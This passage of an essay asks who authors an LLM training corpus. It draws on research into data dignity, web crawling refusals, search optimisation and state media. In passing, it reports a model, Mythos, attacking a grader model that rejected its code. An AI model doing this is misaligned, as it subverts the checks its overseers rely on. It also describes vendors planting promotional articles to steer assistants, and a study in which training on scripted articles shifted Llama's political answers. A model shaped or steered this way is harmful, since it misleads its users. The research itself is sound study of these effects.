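Curators can also be aware of a possible effect without choosing it. Jitsev said that the LAION-5B team had worried less about amplifying bias because it was mainly trying to reproduce earlier results. It is true that nobody chose the effect in such a case, but that description leaves out the important fact that the team had evidently thought of it and given it a low priority.

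### Decisions that add up to something nobody intended

The main objection to the no-author view is that somebody decided to take each step in making C4, even if nobody intended everything the steps produced together. Sternberg makes a similar point about committees. A committee's report may be a compromise that no member wanted, but the members still produced it deliberately, through a procedure for reaching a collective choice.

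Ferguson warned against crediting founders with plans they never had. With a corpus, the more likely mistake is to overlook decisions that people did make. Orr and Crawford observe that very large datasets look objective because their creators seem to choose nothing, taking every cat picture they can find online instead of selecting certain ones. But someone still has to decide how many pictures are enough and how carefully to check the labels, and calling the result unauthored can make those decisions even harder to see.

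Google, for example, did not want to be in the position of saying that some web content was better than other web content, according to the C4 creator whom Orr and Crawford quote. But its researchers had already treated some content as more fit for training than the rest when they filtered the crawl. Withholding the filtered text let the company avoid stating that judgement publicly.

Some creators accepted that the decisions had been theirs. One of C4's creators said that the project's constraints and aims had led the team to build a pipeline that felt "kind of bad and wrong in certain ways". The participants also had ideas about how to do better, and in *Building Better Datasets* (2024), Orr and Crawford draw seven recommendations from the same interviews, on topics such as documentation, consent and harm from unintended uses.

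Knowing Machines, the research project behind the interviews, describes datasets as "profoundly shaped by the intentions of their creators". The interviews only partly support this. The makers of the IKEA Assembly dataset intended to include more women but did not manage to. Their decisions shaped the dataset at least as much as their intentions did, and the no-author view depends on distinguishing decisions from intentions. Knowing Machines also points out that creators often appear as authors on the papers that introduce their datasets, but writing a paper about a dataset does not by itself make someone the dataset's author.

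A defender of the no-author view can accept that people made all these decisions and still deny that the decisions amount to authorship. The directors of *Casino Royale* must each have made hundreds of choices, yet Trogdon thinks the film may have no author. The defender can argue the same about C4. The nine people on the T5 team were presumably committed to building a good language model together, but by one member's account nobody had taken on the job of making the corpus as good as it could be. The lawyers who decided what the team could publish were trying to limit the company's liability. None of these people needed a view on how a model should behave when someone orders it to stop.

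This is a reasonable defence for C4, but it depends on how one team worked. A team that trains models on several versions of a corpus and keeps the version whose model behaves best is no longer making small, unconnected choices. The defence also doesn't free anyone from responsibility, just as the telephone company still had to answer for the hospital's wrong number even though it authored nothing in its white pages.

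### How much of the view survives

The view that no one authored the corpus is defensible as a claim about purpose. Hardly anyone wrote or compiled the scraped text to say how a model should behave, so for much of a model's conduct nobody meets the condition of design. Someone may still meet the conditions of wording, arrangement or answerability.

Even the claim about purpose can stop being true. Suppose a developer releases the toy robot model without knowing that it refuses three times in ten. Nobody has chosen that disposition. A user then reports the refusals, and the developer traces them to three of the ten sentences but trains the next model on the same ten. The text has not changed, but the refusals are now there with the developer's knowledge and consent.

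## The case that everyone who wrote for the web authored it

People wrote most of the sentences in the corpus, so one might conclude that they wrote it together, even if nobody planned it as a whole. "We all wrote it" can mean that contributors deserve credit or pay, that a model is a tool for reusing what many people wrote, or that a model inherits humanity's norms. These claims are independent, and they could all be true even if contributors are not the corpus's authors.

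### Credit and pay

The claim about credit and pay is often called "data dignity", which The Ethical Tech Project's *Data Dignity* traces to the computer scientist Jaron Lanier and the economist Glen Weyl. In USC Annenberg's *Artificial Intelligence gets better when you turn it upside down*, Lanier proposes thinking of AI as a new way for people to collaborate rather than as a new creature. People made the data, and the model finds hidden correspondences in what they did. He considers the two descriptions technically equivalent but prefers the first for practical reasons. Someone who sees a model as a creature will try to persuade it not to do harm, while someone who sees it as a collaboration will look at whose data it learned from.

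UCTV's *Data Dignity and the Inversion of AI* (2023) summarises a talk in which Lanier suggested explaining a model's outputs by calculating how much each input influenced them. He has since compared this with citation in science. "We don't erase each other," he said of scientists in a lecture covered by Brown University's *In visit to Brown, Jaron Lanier says people are thinking about AI* (2026).

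The contributors include people who have only ever voted on Reddit. To train GPT-3, from which ChatGPT descended, OpenAI collected pages linked in Reddit posts that had received at least three karma from users' votes. OpenAI also gave Wikipedia's volunteers extra weight by training GPT-3 on English Wikipedia about 3.4 times over while skipping some of the filtered web pages.

But credit and pay do not depend on authorship. Lanier thinks developers keep the black box closed because they would rather have a deity than a workforce, according to TechCentral.ie. The workforce comparison is apt because workers can be owed wages for a product they did not author. Chuck Close's printers, for example, presumably expected to be paid for their work on his self-portrait.

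Kandpal and Raffel (2025), in *The Most Expensive Part of an LLM should be its Training Data*, estimated what the wages would come to. They asked how much it would cost to hire people to write the same amount of coherent text from scratch. They assumed that a person writes 30 words a minute, with no time to think, and earns $3.85 an hour, the median of the minimum wages in 167 countries. The cost in dollars is then

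C = 3.85 × W / (30 × 60)

where W is the number of words. That is about a fifth of a cent per word, or $150 for a novel of 70,000 words.

Even at that rate, the text cost at least ten times as much as the training for each of the 64 models Kandpal and Raffel studied, released between 2016 and 2024. For GPT-4, it cost about 300 times as much. The text also cost more than a tenth of annual revenue for eight of the ten organisations they compared, and more than the entire annual revenue of three.

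They meant the estimate to be low. It prices the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* at $85,560, when the fifteenth edition cost $32 million to produce, not counting printing. But the method assumes a developer would have to commission every page, whereas most web writers had already written theirs for other reasons. It also values a page of spam as highly as a careful answer of the same length. The estimate is good evidence that developers received an enormous amount of labour for nothing, but much weaker evidence of how much they owe for it.

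Kandpal and Raffel discuss an opposing case, in which a software engineer reads a blog post about the programming language Rust, makes her company's products faster and gets a raise, and nobody thinks she owes the blogger a share. Whether a model developer resembles this engineer affects what the developer owes the blogger, but the blogger is still the author of only the post. The estimate also rests entirely on labour, which the U.S. Supreme Court rejected as a basis for authorship in *Feist*.

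A developer who wanted to credit everyone could not compile the list of names, because most web pages don't identify their author in a form a program can read. Some publishers and platforms get paid, such as Reddit, which has a licensing agreement with OpenAI, but a forum might sell a user's answer without paying the user. Kandpal and Raffel observe that most training text still comes from people who receive nothing.

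### A tool for reusing what others wrote

Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues compare models with writing, print, markets and bureaucracies in *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (2025). A market price condenses what millions of buyers and sellers know and want into one number, which people can act on without understanding how anything is made. A model similarly condenses a vast body of text, losing much of the detail, and lets people rearrange it. On this account, someone who asks a chatbot for help with a cover letter is really dealing with thousands of earlier job applicants and millions of other letter writers.

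Farrell and colleagues argued partly against the idea that large models are agents in the making. That part of their argument is dated, since developers now routinely run these models as agents, but their point about cover letters does not depend on it.

The comparison with prices does little to support the idea that everyone is an author. Every customer who buys bread slightly affects its price, but nobody would say that customers author the price. Some of the other comparisons even count against the idea. Farrell and colleagues also mention gross domestic product, which depends on what millions of people produce and buy, but also on what statisticians decide to count.

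Not everything a model does comes from what people wrote. *Artificial Intelligence and the New Science of Culture* (2026) gives the example of Move 37, which the program AlphaGo played in a game of Go. AlphaGo had estimated a one in ten thousand chance that a human would make that move, and it had learned the move by playing against itself. Lanier's statement that "we are the sources of all AI does" is therefore too strong. It fits a base model better than one that has since learned from rewards for finishing tasks.

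### Inheriting human norms

AI researchers call a system aligned if it acts as people intend and respects what they value. Some of them think that training on human text goes part of the way towards this by itself. In 2026, the Cosmos Institute's *Alignment By Default?* made a case that runs roughly as follows:

1. A model can predict human writing well only if it learns the patterns in that writing.
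2. Many of those patterns are norms. A promise binds the person who makes it, an accusation calls for a reply, and an excuse admits that there was a standard to meet.
3. The meaning of words depends on how people use them, so a model cannot learn the meanings and leave out the norms.
4. A model that predicts well has therefore absorbed a "normative prior", a rough sense of what people do and what counts as a reasonable answer.
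5. Post-training selects from this range of behaviour and adds little that is new.
6. Developers who train on human text should therefore expect a partly aligned model by default.

In the essay, the Cosmos Institute criticizes a common use of the philosopher Nick Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, which holds that almost any level of intelligence could go with almost any goal. The institute accepts the thesis as a point of logic but thinks it misleads people about systems that learned from human writing.

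The norms can be bad. Models "inherit all of us", in the essay's phrase, including the habit of cutting corners under pressure. The essay's example is Mythos, a model Anthropic described in April 2026, which tried to attack another model that had graded its code and rejected it. The Cosmos Institute likens such behaviour to the shortcuts of a desperate professional. But people have misbehaved in so many ways that almost any misbehaviour by a model would resemble something in the human record. Training that rewards high scores might also teach a model to attack graders without any human example.

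The argument is weakest where it moves from learning norms to following them. The essay itself raises the objection that an actor who can play a saint and a villain equally well is not a saint. It answers that a model which has learned the whole range of characters has still learned the structure that makes post-training work. That answer supports the fifth step but weakens the sixth, because if pretraining supplies both the saint and the villain, the people who do the post-training choose which one the model plays.

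In the toy model from the beginning, the robot obeys seven times in ten without any intervention. That is partial alignment by default, but the robot still disobeys three times in ten, which is too often for people near it to feel safe.

The Cosmos Institute cites a March 2026 study that compared base models with their post-trained versions on thousands of human decisions in strategic games. Base models predicted human choices better by nearly ten to one in multi-round games, where people return favours and retaliate, but the post-trained models did better in single-round games. This is good evidence that base models learn how people treat one another. It does not answer the objection, which holds even if the actor knows both parts.

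The essay also names two findings that would count against it. The first is that base models behave no more like humans under one framing of a prompt than under another, which seems very unlikely for any model that predicts text. The second, which would be a much harder test of the argument, is that post-training aligns an agent that has never encountered human language, demonstrations or feedback as easily as it aligns a language model.

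If the argument does succeed, it offers the best support for collective authorship, because no single contributor supplied what the model inherits. The stranger's forum answer explains a norm about apologies, but most of the evidence for that norm comes from people who simply apologised. Still, children also learn when to apologise from a whole community, and its members can pass on that norm together without jointly authoring the children's manners.

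### One part in 115 million

Suppose a woman has written 100,000 words online over twenty years, about as many as in a long novel. At 1.3 tokens per word, that makes 130,000 tokens. Her share of a corpus of 15 trillion tokens is

130,000 / 15,000,000,000,000 ≈ 8.7 × 10⁻⁹

or about one part in 115 million. If the whole corpus shrank to the length of her own writing, her part of it would take up less than a hundredth of a letter.

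At Kandpal and Raffel's rate, she would earn $214 for all twenty years. They also suggest royalties instead of payment in advance. If a developer set aside a billion dollars a year and divided it by token count, she would receive $8.67 a year. Both sums assume that everything she wrote enters the corpus exactly once, which is generous because few of the initial web documents survived the filtering for Olmo 3.

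A person who writes posts for the web is no less their author when the corpus grows. Someone who writes one encyclopedia entry is just as much its author whether the encyclopedia has ten volumes or a thousand. Her small share of the corpus matters only if she claims to be an author of the whole, and then she needs to base that claim on something other than how much she wrote.

She might point to her influence on the model, which need not be proportional to her share. The best-fitting model matches what usually follows each particular string, so what matters is how much of the relevant text is hers. If she wrote k of the K passages on some subject, she supplied roughly k/K of the direct evidence about it, however large the rest of the corpus is. Say she wrote 40 of the 100 posts about repairing an obscure make of accordion, and 40 of the ten million posts about a popular phone. She supplied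 40 per cent of the evidence about the accordion and 0.0004 per cent of the evidence about the phone, with the same number of posts. (The fraction is only a rough guide, because a neural network also learns about one accordion from posts about others.)

Measuring a text's influence directly is difficult. Kandpal and Raffel explain that researchers usually define a text's value by how much less likely a given output becomes if they leave the text out of training. Calculating this exactly would mean training a new model for each text, so researchers use approximations. Kandpal and Raffel doubt that the approximations that need less computation are reliable enough for deciding who gets paid. Wührl, Ruckdeschel and colleagues (2026) call attribution "still largely unsolved" in *A Human-Centric Framework for Data Attribution in Large Language Models*.

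For the phone, even a perfect measurement of this kind would put each writer's influence near zero, because leaving out any one of the ten million posts would change practically nothing. Yet if all of them were left out, the model would have very little information about the phone. Such contributions matter only together, which is a reason to deal with contributors as a group. Wührl and colleagues mention a proposal for a large coalition of contributors to bargain with AI companies.

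Influence is not authorship. Frankie Laine influenced *Blazing Saddles* by singing its title song, but he thought the film was a serious western. Similarly, a woman who writes online about repairing accordions may determine much of a model's output about them without knowing it.

### Who is missing and who refuses

"Everyone who wrote for the web" is a much smaller group than humanity, so models trained on their writing do not quite reflect all of humanity. Many people have never published a word online, and filters favour some of those who have. Languages are also very unevenly represented. Half of the million most visited websites are mainly in English and only 6 per cent are mainly in Spanish, according to Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2025), in *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases*.

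Those who did write for the web have no joint commitment to making a corpus, and their aims often conflict. Wührl and colleagues point out that even travel bloggers write for different mixtures of money, reputation and enjoyment. Some writers want to be paid for their own work but use other people's for free through AI systems. When the programmers' forum Stack Overflow announced a deal with an AI developer, some angry users began deleting their old answers, and the site banned them. If they broke any obligation, it was to the company that ran the site, not to co-authors.

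Refusal has become widespread. *Consent in Crisis* (Longpre, Mahari and colleagues, 2024), a study by the Data Provenance Initiative, a group of researchers who study training data, audited 14,000 web domains that had supplied text to the corpora C4, RefinedWeb and Dolma. The sample included the 2,000 domains that contributed the most tokens to each corpus, about 3,950 in all after allowing for overlap, and 10,000 chosen at random from the ten million domains that all three corpora share.

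For each domain, they gathered monthly copies of the site's terms of service and robots.txt from January 2016 to April 2024. Robots.txt is a file in which a site's owner can ask particular crawlers to keep out of some or all of the site's pages. They counted a token as restricted by robots.txt if its domain fully excluded the crawler of at least one AI developer or web archive.

Such exclusions covered about 1 per cent of the tokens in the three corpora in mid-2023 and 5 to 7 per cent by April 2024. Among the largest domains, the figure rose from under 3 per cent to between 20 and 33 per cent in a year, and for large news sites from 3 per cent to nearly 45 per cent. Terms of service restricted more, covering 45 per cent of all tokens in C4. In C4's largest domains, sites had closed 25.9 per cent of tokens to OpenAI but only 4.1 per cent to Meta.

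Later counts used different samples, so the rows below do not form a single trend. The latest comes from AnswerIndex's *llms.txt Adoption & AI Crawler Blocking Index (Nov 25, 2026)* (2026). GPTBot is the crawler OpenAI uses to collect training data.

| Source | Date | Sample | Crawler | Share blocking it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Longpre and colleagues | April 2024 | All tokens in three corpora | Any of several AI or archive crawlers | 5–7% |
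| Longpre and colleagues | April 2024 | Tokens from the largest domains | Any of several AI or archive crawlers | 20–33% |
| Bouchaud and Ramaciotti | September 2025 | Million most visited sites | GPTBot | 10.6% |
| Bouchaud and Ramaciotti | September 2025 | Thousand most visited sites | GPTBot | 25.2% |
| AnswerIndex | November 2026 | 6,368 of the top 10,000 sites, those with a readable robots.txt | GPTBot | 16.8% |

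Where crawlers respect these refusals, the refusals change who "everyone" includes. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found that 55.4 per cent of news outlets rated "high" for factual reporting blocked GPTBot, against 3.7 per cent of those rated "low". A developer who obeys robots.txt will therefore tend to lose a disproportionate share of the more careful reporters.

The refusals are harder to interpret as evidence about writers, because a website's owner decides what goes into robots.txt. The stranger who explained apologies has neither refused nor agreed to anything, whether her forum blocks crawlers or lets them in. Longpre and colleagues set out to measure what site administrators intended, and declined to treat the absence of a restriction as consent.

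Sometimes even a site's owner has not chosen whether to allow crawlers. For domains that have joined its service since September 2026, the internet company Cloudflare blocks training crawlers by default on pages with advertisements, as it announced in *Your site, your rules* (2026). *terms.txt* (Chowdhury, 2026) reports that more than a fifth of the web uses Cloudflare. It also reports that GPTBot is the AI crawler that sites most often forbid by name and also the one they most often allow by name.

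AI companies are making it easier for websites to refuse training, but they haven't legally bound themselves to comply. In October 2026, OpenAI promised in *Making it easier for websites to express AI training preferences* to honour a shared robots.txt signal that asks all participating companies not to train on a site. Abu-Fadel (2026) reports in *Four AI firms back training opt-out token, but enforcement remains voluntary* that Anthropic, Google and Microsoft have also backed the signal.

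A refusal does not remove text that a crawler has already copied. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti sampled FineWeb-Edu, a corpus of educational web pages. More than 20 per cent of the tokens collected before 2024 came from domains that, by August 2025, barred Common Crawl from those same pages. The people who wrote those pages are still their authors, but if any of them now object to the use of their text, it would be strange to say they coauthored the corpus.

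### Speakers and their language

A weaker version of the claim survives, that contributors relate to a corpus roughly as speakers relate to a language. Farrell and Shalizi (2026), in *AI as Social Technology*, say that large models resemble "libraries and languages" as well as markets and bureaucracies. A speaker may coin a word that everyone adopts, and one person may supply much of what a model learns about an accordion, but neither has authored the whole language or corpus.

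On this version, "everyone wrote the corpus" is true only in the sense that each person wrote some of it. Thirty pupils who each hand in an essay have not together written a book with thirty chapters. Similarly, contributors to the web did not together design or arrange the corpus. Each meets the condition of wording for their own pages, and others may fairly ask them to correct those pages.

The comparison with English fails on ownership, because nobody owns the language. Farrell and colleagues describe a long-standing tension between people who produce information and those who distribute it, and they worry that a few owners of large models will keep most of the gains. Someone who coins a word can go on using the rest of the language for free, while the woman who wrote 40 posts about an accordion may have to pay for a subscription to ask a model how to repair one.

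## Search ranking, advertising and state media as shapers of the text

The woman who wrote 40 posts about an accordion chose her own subject and words. Many people who write for the web have less freedom, because they write for money and in whatever form earns it. The third answer to the question of who authored a corpus is that individuals write the text, but platforms and institutions largely determine what they write, what others copy and what anyone sees. On this view, the writers resemble the printers who made Chuck Close's self-portrait, provided that someone is in Close's position. The two main candidates are the companies that run search engines and governments that control the press.

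### Writing to rank

Most web pages are free to read, so their owners have to earn money in other ways. Many sell advertising, and others use affiliate links, which can earn a site a commission when a visitor follows the link and buys something (Fortune, 2024). Income from either depends on how many people visit, and many visitors arrive by clicking a link near the top of a page of search results.

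Suppose a man has tested two kettles and could write an honest paragraph comparing them. He notices that the top search results all rank ten kettles, so he writes a list of ten, including eight he has never touched. Nobody at the search company asked him to. Adapting pages to rank well is called search engine optimisation, and Fortune put the size of the business at $76 billion in 2023.

In *Is Google Getting Worse?*, Bevendorff, Wiegmann and colleagues (2024) measured how often search engines return pages with affiliate links. For about a year, ending in September 2023, they repeatedly ran 7,392 queries such as "best headphones" and "best anvils" on Google (through a privacy service), Bing and DuckDuckGo. Affiliate links appeared on 29 per cent of the pages Google returned and on just over 40 per cent of those from the other two. In ClueWeb22, a large collection of popular web pages, the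 figure was 2.35 per cent.

Part of that gap arises because the queries asked for product reviews. When the researchers ran the same queries on a simple research engine that searches ClueWeb22 by keyword, 18 per cent of the results had affiliate links. But within the commercial engines' results, higher-ranked pages had, on average, more affiliate links and longer, more repetitive text, though these averages could not be used to predict any single page's rank. Google's ranking updates removed some spam, and its results improved somewhat over the year, but affiliate pages slowly became more common again between updates.

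Some optimised pages are good, and optimisation helps people find them. But in *Does Search Engine Optimization come along with high-quality content?* (Schultheiß, 2023), 61 people judged health pages and rated those without optimisation as more expert.

Crawlers mostly follow links instead of search results, so the figure for a corpus should be closer to ClueWeb22's 2.35 per cent than to Google's 29. Ranking affects a corpus more indirectly, by changing which pages people bother to write, as with the man who never wrote his honest paragraph about two kettles.

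### What web text consists of

In *Organize the Web*, Wettig, Lo and colleagues (2025) sorted 200 billion tokens of Common Crawl text into 24 topics and 24 formats to find out what kinds of page a corpus contains. They had a large language model label a sample of pages, then trained two small classifiers to reproduce its labels. The classifiers agreed with the large model more than 90 per cent of the time where it was confident.

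No topic dominates. Entertainment is the largest at 8.1 per cent, followed by politics at 7.9 and finance and business at 7.5, while science and technology make up 4.1. Formats are less evenly distributed. The table lists some of them, with their shares after each of two widely used quality filters.

| Format | After basic cleaning | After the FineWeb-Edu filter | After the DCLM-fastText filter |
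|---|---|---|---|
| Personal blog | 22.9% | 16.2% | 26.0% |
| Product page | 11.5% | 4.1% | 2.8% |
| News article | 9.0% | 6.7% | 3.9% |
| Comment section or forum | 8.3% | 4.4% | 12.4% |
| Encyclopedia-style article | 3.6% | 15.2% | 6.9% |
| An organisation's own news | 3.4% | 2.6% | 0.6% |
| Listicle, such as a "top 10" | 3.1% | 2.8% | 3.1% |
| Spam or advertisements | 2.2% | 0.5% | 1.4% |

Product pages, organisations' news and "about" pages, listicles and spam together make up 21.9 per cent of the cleaned text, nearly as much as personal blogs. Both filters remove most of the product pages but leave the share of listicles almost unchanged, so a listicle about kettles is more likely to survive than a manufacturer's own product page.

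These figures are only a rough guide to the influence of money, because the classifiers labelled pages by what they look like and had no information about who paid for them. A university's course description counts as a product page, and a blog full of affiliate links counts as a personal blog.

A growing share of web pages have no human writer. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) estimates that 30.2 per cent of the long pages in Common Crawl's August 2026 archive contained text that AI had written or edited, about twice the share for shorter pages. The share across all pages was just under a quarter. According to *SlopShape* (2026), such text is most common on commercial sites, where income depends most directly on visits. A kettle seller, for example, can now have a model write a separate page for every kind of kettle anyone might search for.

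### Writing for models

Search engines increasingly answer questions themselves. Grossman (2026), in *How Generative AI Disrupts Search*, found that Google displayed an AI-written overview above its ordinary results for 51.5 per cent of a representative set of real queries. Publishers therefore want to be cited in the answer as well as ranked in the results. Trying to achieve this is called generative engine optimisation, and *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines* (2026) reviews 45 studies of it.

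A page can influence an AI system's answer in two ways. It may have been in the pretraining corpus, or the system may retrieve it from the web when someone asks a question and add its text to the prompt. Only the first affects the model itself.

Common Crawl itself has encouraged businesses to use the first route. In September 2025, Stephen Burns, who leads its work on web intelligence, warned them in a blog post, *From SEO to AIO*, that "if you're not in the crawl, you're not in the model." He advised them to check that they were not blocking AI crawlers, to publish in English as well as their own language, and to spread their text over several sites so that some of it would survive filtering. Common Crawl has since marked the post obsolete.

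Burns, who repairs motorcycles in his garage, said customers had begun telling him that ChatGPT had recommended him. But he had also made sure that the garage ranked well in local searches, so ChatGPT may have retrieved his page. He conceded that a page can be retrieved without having been in the training data. He claimed that a page's absence from that data makes retrieval much less likely, but gave no measurements.

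In a second post, *How SEOs Are Using Common Crawl's Web Graph Data* (2026), Burns described how search marketers had begun to study Common Crawl's data on links between websites. One consultant had built a free tool covering about 18 million domains. The marketers reason that Common Crawl visits well-connected sites more often, which puts more copies of those sites into the archives and so gives them more weight in training.

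It is doubtful that repeated crawling gives a page more weight when a developer removes duplicates. For Olmo 3, the Allen Institute kept only one version of each page, so a page that appeared in fifty releases of Common Crawl had no more weight than a page that appeared in one. Frequent visits could still help a site by capturing more of its pages. Burns treats the effect as an open question. The best-connected domains are among those that AI systems cite most, but he thinks the main reason is probably genuine authority.

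His post also reports preliminary figures from a marketer, Brie Moreau, which suggest that ordinary search ranking still matters a great deal. AI systems cited the top Google result 46 to 48 per cent of the time and the tenth result about 20 per cent of the time. Comparative listicles received 32.5 per cent of all citations, a large share for a format that makes up about 3 per cent of web text, though the two figures count different things.

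Some businesses already sell text written for AI systems. In *GEOHunter*, Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026) investigated one in China. They invented a company, paid a vendor for two articles promoting it, and noted which accounts published them. They found more accounts by searching for the other clients these accounts promoted, and analysed 1,985 that had published an estimated 466,357 promotional articles. On the video platform Bilibili, which also hosts articles, the typical account had nine followers. Hardly anyone sought out these articles, so the business depended on search engines and AI assistants to find them.

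The researchers then asked nine assistants questions a buyer might ask. Accounts in the network had written 4.5 per cent of the pages the assistants cited, or 20 per cent on the broadest count, which includes genuine coverage of the clients. In a separate set of questions, the network's clients appeared in the answers 52 per cent of the time and the leading brands 68 per cent of the time. But clients with more articles were not named more often, so the study is better evidence that assistants retrieve the articles than that the articles cause the recommendations. The study also covers only retrieval, although the articles are on public pages that a crawler could copy.

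Unlike most writing on the web, these articles are meant to tell a model how to behave. Whoever commissions an article praising a bicycle wants an assistant to recommend that bicycle. The article is therefore a specification for what the assistant should say about bicycles, and it has an author, or at least a client.

### Six studies of state media

Governments have long tried to influence what people read, and China's central authorities sometimes send newspapers a script. Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) looked for the effects of such text on training data and on models' answers in *State media control influences large language models*, a *Nature* paper that reports six studies, five of them about China.

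In Study 1, the researchers assembled two collections of what they call state-coordinated media. One contained 530,694 newspaper articles that earlier research had traced to government scripts, and the other contained 198,872 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches Xi Jinping Thought. They compared both with the 189 million Chinese documents in CulturaX, an open corpus derived from Common Crawl.

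They measured how many five-word sequences two documents had in common. If no sequence occurs twice in the same document, their measure comes to

similarity = s / √(mn)

where m and n are the numbers of sequences in the two documents and s is the number they share. They counted a score of 0.2 or more as a match. Two documents with 100 sequences each would reach that score by sharing 20. Two assistants checked a sample of pairs that scored between 0.2 and 0.3, and judged that 86 and 95 per cent of them, respectively, involved copying.

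About 3.1 million documents (1.64 per cent) matched. The share was 24 per cent among documents that mentioned plenary sessions of the Communist Party's Central Committee, and roughly the overall rate among documents about football or the weather.

The researchers point out that 1.64 per cent is about 41 times the share of documents from Chinese Wikipedia's own site. That comparison favours state media, because it includes official text wherever it appears but Wikipedia's text only on Wikipedia. When they searched for Wikipedia's text in the same way, they found it in 0.13 per cent of documents, which reduces the ratio to about 12.

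Only 12 per cent of the matching documents came from known government or news websites. The ten sites with the most matches included a biotechnology company's site, a machinery manufacturer's site and a site for reading fiction. Most of the matching pages shared only some passages with the official text. Waight and colleagues think official phrases have spread across the Chinese internet mostly by imitation, without anyone ordering each website to use them.

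Companies do not publish their training data, so the second study tested whether commercial models had memorised official phrases. The researchers gave five models from OpenAI and Anthropic the first ten words of 1,000 twenty-word phrases typical of state-coordinated media and 1,000 typical of other Chinese web text. The models came close to reproducing the rest of the official phrases between 3 and almost 10 per cent of the time, at least as often as for ordinary phrases. This is good evidence that the models had trained on the official phrases, but it doesn't show whether the phrases came from a newspaper or from another site, such as the biotechnology company's.

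In Study 3, the researchers tested for cause and effect by continuing the pretraining of Llama 2 13B, an open model that had seen very little Chinese. They trained each version on one of three sets of Chinese documents: scripted news, other news from state-controlled media on similar topics, or general web text. They then trained every version to answer questions, using the same English examples, and had GPT-4o judge which answers were more favourable to China's government.

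After training on only 6,400 scripted articles, the model gave a more favourable answer than the original almost 80 per cent of the time when asked in Chinese, compared with about 50 per cent if the training had made no difference. The other two sets also made the answers more favourable, but by less. When asked whether China is an autocracy, the original model and the version trained on general web text both answered that it is, while the model trained on 64,000 scripted articles answered that China is a democracy. The scripted articles, which were in simplified Chinese, also affected answers in other languages, most of all in Japanese and traditional Chinese, which share many characters with it.

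This is the only one of the six studies in which Waight and colleagues changed the training data themselves, so it is their best evidence of causation. But they trained Llama on the articles at the end of its pretraining, when the articles probably had more influence than they would have had in the middle of a large mixture. They do not know how closely the experiment resembles commercial training, and say it shows only that the mechanism is plausible. They replicated the effect with a later model, Llama 3.1.

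If Chinese training text makes models more favourable to China's government, a commercial model should give more favourable answers in Chinese than in English. To test this in Study 4, the researchers asked GPT-3.5 the same political questions in both languages. They translated the answers so that nine assistants could compare them without knowing which language each prompt had used. For questions about China, the assistants found the answer to the Chinese prompt more favourable 75.3 per cent of the time. For other questions, the figure was 52.8 per cent, which is no better than chance.

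With a language model as the judge, the figures for China were 68.8 per cent for Claude Sonnet, 72.6 for GPT-3.5, 84.0 for GPT-4o and 88.2 for Claude Opus. Each company's larger model showed the larger difference. Several models were also more favourable to Russia and North Korea in Chinese, but the results for Britain and the United States showed no clear pattern.

In Study 5, the researchers repeated the comparison with questions about Xi Jinping or the Communist Party that people had actually put to ChatGPT or posted on two Chinese question-and-answer sites. The answers were again more favourable in Chinese.

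Study 6 looked for the same pattern elsewhere, in 37 countries that are each home to at least 70 per cent of the speakers of their national language. These countries were chosen so that one government's media would be likely to account for much of the text in each language. Four commercial models answered questions about each country in its own language and in English. The less free a country's press, the more the answers in its own language tended to favour its government. In the countries with the freest press, the answers in the two languages were similar, or those in the local language were slightly more critical.

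The last three studies examine models that people actually used, but they show only a correlation. People who write in Chinese may think better of China's government for reasons unrelated to scripts, and companies may post-train their models differently across languages. Waight and colleagues accept that no single study is decisive, but argue that state control of the media best explains all six together. Study 3 supports their argument, because scripted articles had more effect than unscripted ones on similar subjects.

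The researchers also acknowledge that they could not measure all of the state's influence on text, and that nobody can observe what a commercial model would have been like without it. A company might remove the difference between languages by translating every question into English first, but that would only hide the influence. The published figures come from models that companies have since replaced, though the researchers report that they replicated studies 2, 4 and 6 with the newest models available at publication.

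### Whether an incentive can be an author

Unlike Chuck Close, who told his printers what he wanted, no search company told the man to recommend eight kettles he had never touched. Google would probably have preferred him to test them. During the year that Bevendorff and colleagues studied, it made several ranking changes meant to favour helpful pages and better product reviews.

Suppose a magazine's stories are long because it pays its writers by the word rather than by the story. The rate of pay explains a feature of the whole magazine that no individual writer intended, but a rate of pay has no intentions either. The publisher designed that feature if she chose the rate to get long stories, but the length is a by-product if she chose it to make the accounts easier.

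A ranking system, like a rate of pay, gives writers an incentive but has no message of its own. It would rank a list of the ten worst kettles as highly as a list of the ten best if both brought the same clicks and links. It can explain why so much of a corpus consists of lists, but neither the system nor the people who run it wrote them. Others can still reasonably ask those people to change a system that rewards reviews of untested products.

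The campaign for the bicycle brand changed the form of its articles but kept their message. In March 2026, a national television programme in China exposed the trade in articles for AI assistants, using ranked lists as its example. Tang and colleagues found that rankings fell from half of the network's articles on Bilibili in December 2025 to 18 per cent in September 2026. The bicycle campaign kept using them until early September, then switched within days to other forms, mainly articles that dismissed rankings as misleading before explaining the brand's "real" standing. The timing doesn't prove why the sellers changed course. They kept praising the bicycle because the client was still paying them to.

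A propaganda office is more like the client, since it has a message and sometimes writes the wording too. It wants the press as a whole to describe the government in a certain way, and the press does so partly because of that wish. It therefore meets the conditions of wording and design for the scripted articles. But it wrote for newspaper readers, and Waight and colleagues believe that its influence on models has so far been indirect and unintentional.

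The propaganda office resembles the clerk whose diary became her successor's instructions, but unlike her, it was trying to determine what people would read and repeat about the government. A model that calls China a democracy is repeating what the office wanted repeated. The office therefore has a better claim than the clerk to have authored the result, even if it never thought of a machine as one of its readers.

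The claim applies to only a small part of a model's behaviour, because a government's influence on a subject is proportional to its share of the text about it. Official phrasing is common in Chinese documents about the Central Committee, but a propaganda office has little reason to write about everyday subjects such as kettles.

Governments also shape a corpus by removing text. If a censor deleted the three sentences in the toy corpus in which the robot refuses, the model would learn that robots always obey, even though the censor wrote nothing. Because censors choose what to leave out, they come closer to meeting the condition of arrangement than the condition of wording. They differ from curators mainly because they work on the web itself rather than on a copy of it.

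This influence need not be sinister. In a smaller study of vaccination schedules, Waight and colleagues found signs that public health authorities also affect models' answers. But the researchers worry that governments now have a reason to write for models deliberately. A propaganda office would hardly need to change its methods, because it already produces large amounts of text in uniform wording, which the researchers expect to increase an institution's influence. State-owned outlets also often let anyone read their text for free, while many independent newspapers charge readers or block crawlers.

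## Crawlers, filters and mixtures: the case that curators are the authors

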